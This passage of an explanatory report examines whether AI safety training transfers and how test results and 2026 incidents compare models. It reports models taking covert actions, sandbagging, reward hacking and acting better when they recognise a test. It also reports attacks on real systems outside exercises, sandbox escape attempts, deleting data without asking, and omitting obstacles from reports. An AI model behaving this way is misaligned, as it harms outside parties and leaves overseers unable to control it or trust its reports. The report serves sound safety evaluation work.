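| Multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations | The copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst |
| Chat | The first two copies did about equally well on most tests, and as well as or better than the third |
| Agentic tasks | On average, no significant difference between the three |

Even among the multiple-choice questions, the copies differed less on a set drawn from a textbook than on the set the training documents were based on. Their ranking on the test closest to those documents was therefore almost no help in predicting their ranking on agentic tasks.

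OpenAI ran each condition only once. It deliberately gave the copies no safety training, so the result concerns what models learn from stories about AI and does not contradict the stronger effects of direct safety training. OpenAI also acknowledges that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which the study did not control for.

### Safety training that carried over

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts.

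They then tested the models on 26 evaluations unlike the training data, covering more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both. This is much better evidence of transfer than a good result on new examples of the training tasks would be. A few serious failures remained after training.

The trained models could also have behaved well because they recognised the tests. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers changed what this reasoning said about the situation, the models took covert actions less often if it described the situation as a test and more often if it did not. Evaluation awareness therefore affects the behaviour directly, and the researchers could not rule out that it produced part of the improvement.

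Test awareness alone could explain the fall in o3's covert action rate to 0.4% only if the trained model recognised at least about 97% of the tests. This rough estimate assumes that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training did not change its behaviour when it doesn't. Its covert rate in unrecognised tests would then still be at least 13%, so for the overall rate to be 0.4%, at most 0.4/13 of the tests, or about 3%, could go unrecognised.

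The calculation treats all the environments as alike. If the model mainly recognised tests in environments where covert actions had been common, a lower overall share of recognised tests would be enough to explain the whole drop. Awareness can also greatly lower the measured rate without explaining the whole drop. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, its covert rate in the rest would be 4%, ten times the published rate but still well below 13%. Estimating how the model behaves in ordinary use requires the rate for unrecognised tests, but a model's written reasoning only partly shows what it has recognised.

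#### Training on good traits

OpenAI reports broader transfer in a later experiment. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, using realistic conversations in health, law, education and other fields. Compared with a copy given the same amount of reinforcement learning without these conversations, the model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks not used in training, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

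The researchers also limited the training to health conversations, and the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. When they instead removed all health and science conversations, it still improved on health tests that used criteria written by doctors.

The 53 benchmarks are not independent, because they all compare the same two models and some share a subject or scoring method. If they were independent, an improvement on 44 of them would be extremely unlikely by chance. The developer reported these results itself, and several of the tests are internal. Its report gives no evidence on whether the improved model recognised more of the tests.

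### When the benchmark and the judge decide the result

The conclusions of all these experiments depend on the tests used to compare the copies. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a different test can reverse a conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four question sets.

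Training Llama 8B on mathematics from GSM8K greatly reduced its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench but increased it on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails. A study that used only one of these benchmarks could therefore have found that the training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which it used.

The results also depended on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one judge to detect harmful content and another to check whether the model complied with the request. When the smallest model was trained on a fifth dataset, of general instructions, the two judges' scores often showed opposite trends. Both judges could be right, because a model can partly comply with a request and still give a safe answer.

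The table shows the percentage of answers that the first judge rated harmful. For each dataset, it uses the trained copy that was most accurate on the task.

| Training | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with explanations | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false questions (BoolQ) | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

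Before training, Llama was the safest of the three models and Qwen 4B was by far the least safe. Training on true-or-false questions exactly reversed this order. A ranking of models as released may therefore not predict their ranking after a customer has fine-tuned them.

Some of these figures do not measure safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, which explains much of the apparent jump to 48.7% and 35.8%. True-or-false training caused similar problems, so the reversed order may also be partly a measurement error.

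This could happen at the hospital if it trained a model to answer every alert with "attack" or "false alarm". The model might sort alerts more accurately but lose the ability to explain a doubtful case to a human. Its score on an ordinary safety benchmark would have little to do with either ability.

### What helps training carry over

Teaching a model the reasons for its rules may help, as varied training prompts did in Anthropic's experiment and training on general traits did in OpenAI's. Anthropic first trained models on documents that discuss the specification they should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. This reduced misalignment on unfamiliar agentic tasks more than fine-tuning alone or a version of deliberative alignment did. The advantage over fine-tuning alone held with both 1,250 and 80,000 fine-tuning examples. OpenAI's documents about fictional AI systems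 had no such effect on agentic tasks. However, OpenAI left out the later safety training, so the documents may work only in combination with it.

Training on documents seems to work less well when they contradict what the model has already learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. If it had really believed cheating was compatible with good behaviour, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly elsewhere.

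But it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs of the others. An inoculation prompt, by contrast, kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated. (Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their own models, so this remedy may depend on the model or the training.)

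Jose and Stastny then tried documents that linked cheating to something new, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. When the model learned to cheat, it also adopted this moral reasoning. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. The evidence for this explanation comes from only one base model and one set of coding exercises. Still, the experiment shows that what a model says about a behaviour does not always predict what it will do after further training.

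Safety may also be harder to transfer than ability for a more basic reason. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that the relation between a task and a safe way of doing it can be more complex than the relation between the task and any way of doing it. For example, an agent that has learned to delete old files can do the same in a new system, but to do it safely it also has to know which files people there still need, which differs between systems. If so, more training on the same few tasks would improve safety on those tasks but not much on new ones.

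### Why deliberately trained models may be unusual

Experimenters usually push one behaviour much further than a developer would. Jose and Stastny's models cheated on nearly every exercise by the end of training, and Golechha and colleagues took most of the versions they tested from just after cheating had peaked. A strong push makes effects on other behaviours easier to detect, but it may also link behaviours that are not linked when models differ only slightly, as ordinary models do.

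Domingues and colleagues also found that copies with very high misalignment rates had similar patterns across the eight behaviours, while copies with low or moderate rates differed more from one another. Ordinary released models presumably resemble the second group. If so, a single safety score would be less informative to a buyer than experiments with extreme models suggest.

Released models have usually gone through several rounds of safety training, which many of these experiments omitted or shortened. That training may prevent the effects or, as the work on conditional misalignment suggests, limit them to situations nobody has tested. Tests of released models, and the incidents those models have caused, could show which is more common.

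The effects of narrow training also depend on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before narrow training to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. The same training may therefore expose different weaknesses in different models.

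## Pre-release tests and incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each leading model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in tests before release. Government testers publish their own results, and in 2026 several organisations disclosed incidents in which models under test attacked real systems. Unlike most academic studies, these reports cover models that buyers are choosing between now. Each report compares only a few models, so it can show whether the more capable ones behaved better or worse in particular cases, but not how strongly capability and conduct correlate.

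### A more capable successor

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and is clearly more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports higher scores for Astra than for Sol at exploiting software flaws (Engadget, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*) and at ordinary computer work (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could take over a simulated company network. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that Astra did so in all 11 completed runs, while Sol never did.

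The table lists these results alongside tests of conduct. The last row comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and the other conduct results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: exploiting software flaws | OpenAI | 78.5% | 100% |
| Capability: ordinary computer work | OpenAI | 65.7% | 72.6% |
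| Capability: taking over a simulated network | AISI | 0% | 100% |
| Misconduct: attacking a decoy outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Misconduct: working around a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Misconduct: harmful side effects in office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misconduct: falsifying data | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Misconduct: completing an attack outside the exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

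Astra behaved much better than Sol on every test of conduct in the table except AISI's, where it behaved much worse.

In both the decoy test and AISI's test, the model works on a very hard security exercise without the usual safeguards, and the testers check whether it attacks something outside the exercise. Both tests followed real incidents. Yet they rank the two models in opposite orders.

One possible reason is that completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra has more skill. The wording of the instructions also has a large effect. In an earlier set of AISI results, which OpenAI includes in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. This is a 30-fold difference, compared with a roughly fivefold difference between Astra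 and Sol. The 12% is far below the 29.2% that AISI published later, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the test.

In Astra's favour, the same test showed that it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never did. But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

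Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. This is AISI's main reservation about the results, and it applies to favourable results too. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Tests built around an older model's failures also tend to favour its successor. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which attacking models designed to defeat earlier GPT models. It also created the decoy test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Astra's clean record on that test is good evidence that it avoids this failure, but a fair ranking would also need tests built around Astra's own failures.

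Capability scores can be misleading too. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If testers count a cheating run as a success, cheating raises the model's capability score, which creates an artificial link between capability and misconduct.

### Other models from OpenAI

Sol can be compared with its two sibling models from the same generation, Terra and Luna. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical questions for clinicians, Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7. In OpenAI's simulated office work, Terra caused harmful side effects in 13.5% of runs, Sol in 18.8% and Luna in 19.7%.

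When the models also received a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol, 5.7% for Terra and 7.2% for Luna. Sol, the best of the three on the health test, now had the highest rate, although some of these small differences may be due to chance. The policy also narrowed the gap between Sol and Astra from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0. How much the choice of model matters therefore depends partly on how the buyer sets the model up.

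OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was again more capable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and nine points higher on one of scientific work. Its conduct did not improve in the same way. The new system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports similar results on most alignment tests, but the model more often left out obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted it to refuse more high-risk requests.

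Capability rose in both upgrades, while conduct improved on most tests in the first and hardly changed in the second. Two upgrades from one company show that a higher capability score does not always bring better conduct, but they are far too few to estimate how often it does.

### Seventeen actions and two

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its security exercises had taken action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

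The 19 out-of-bounds actions occurred in ten runs. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%).

The incident suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour than Sol in this exercise. If the models were equally prone to it and the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than Sol, the comparison was unfair.

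The incident also did not show that the other models were safe. Five other models took no such action in a combined 44 runs, or about nine each. But a model that acted out of bounds in 21% of runs would still have about a 12% chance of not doing so in nine independent runs.

### Incidents that audits did not predict

Anthropic disclosed four further incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The exercises were meant to run without an internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misconduct this severe.

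It then built simulations of similar situations and tested eight models in them. The first was a security exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its stated limits. The second was a set of ordinary technical tasks that a model could complete only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it worked.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
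|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. With eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.7 to 0.7, but these results don't support using one ranking to predict the other. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of the models it compared, never tried to leave the sandbox but had the third-highest rate of severe harm in the security exercise.

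Mythos 5 did badly on both tests, which fits its record in the incidents. Anthropic calls it the worst on both, but by these figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Anthropic designed the simulations after the incidents, partly to reproduce them, so the match does not count as a successful forecast. Anthropic also doubts that the simulations rank its models precisely, because an automated auditor adapted each run to provoke misconduct. In every run of the security exercise with severe harm, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake, which was correct because the exercise was a simulation.

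A third simulation recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a copy of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. The test can identify an extreme model, but it cannot rank the released models because they all had the same result.

#### Choosing between two versions of one model

Anthropic had also relied on its alignment tests to choose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It trained one version with some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

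It now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. On a later test of whether models twist evidence to justify continuing a task, a copy with more such training averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1. The original tests had not shown a clear enough difference between the two candidates to decide between them.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, underwent a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic's staff used it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. Long tasks on connected systems were hard to test in 24 hours.

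### Forecasts from past work

Testers can make tests more like real use by starting from real requests. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each, it kept the conversation up to the final turn, had both Sol and Astra produce a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the responses of any software they called. An automated monitor then graded misconduct by severity.

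Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct (0.063% of tasks), such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's reduction relative to Sol runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Milder flags were also less common for Astra (13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for Sol). Astra received more flags than Sol in one category, searching for login credentials.

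This is better evidence about everyday conduct than a scenario designed to provoke a failure, but it still depends on how real the simulation seemed. OpenAI asked a judging model to pick the real record from a pair, and the judge picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. However, its advantage over Sol was about the same on tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation.

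The simulation also covers only OpenAI's own coding work, and OpenAI cautions against treating it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. It replayed only the last turn of each task, which can contain many steps, but Anthropic's incidents developed over runs of about 10 to 34 hours.

Tests that use real requests do not always produce realistic error rates, because testers may choose the hardest requests. OpenAI's "production benchmarks" use conversations representative of difficult cases from actual use. Testers can compare two models on those cases, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

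The hospital could run a similar simulation on its past alerts, but not to compare rare, serious failures. At the rates OpenAI found, a test on 300 cases would show no serious failure at all with a probability of 83% for Astra and 67% for Sol. Distinguishing the two reliably would take about 30,000 cases per model. For the milder faults, about 630 per model would be enough. (Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.)

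Capability tests can also differ from real use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI's simulated network had no human defenders or real users, so Astra's perfect record there does not show that it could defeat a competent security team.

In one case reported by OpenAI, gains on the newer HealthBench Professional predicted gains on the company's other held-out evaluations much better than gains on the original HealthBench did. OpenAI believes the original is approaching a ceiling set by noise. This supports replacing a benchmark that is near its ceiling, although OpenAI gives no correlation and does not say that the other evaluations measured conduct.

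### Which results become public

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If one company found four of its five incidents and another found two of its 20, the published counts would make the second company look safer.

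Release decisions also affect which models outsiders can compare. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and links this to concern that safeguards might not contain unsanctioned attacks by future models. If developers hold back the models that do worst on alignment tests, range restriction will weaken any correlation between the released models' scores and later incidents. A test that keeps badly behaved models off the market could therefore look uninformative to researchers who can study only the models that passed.
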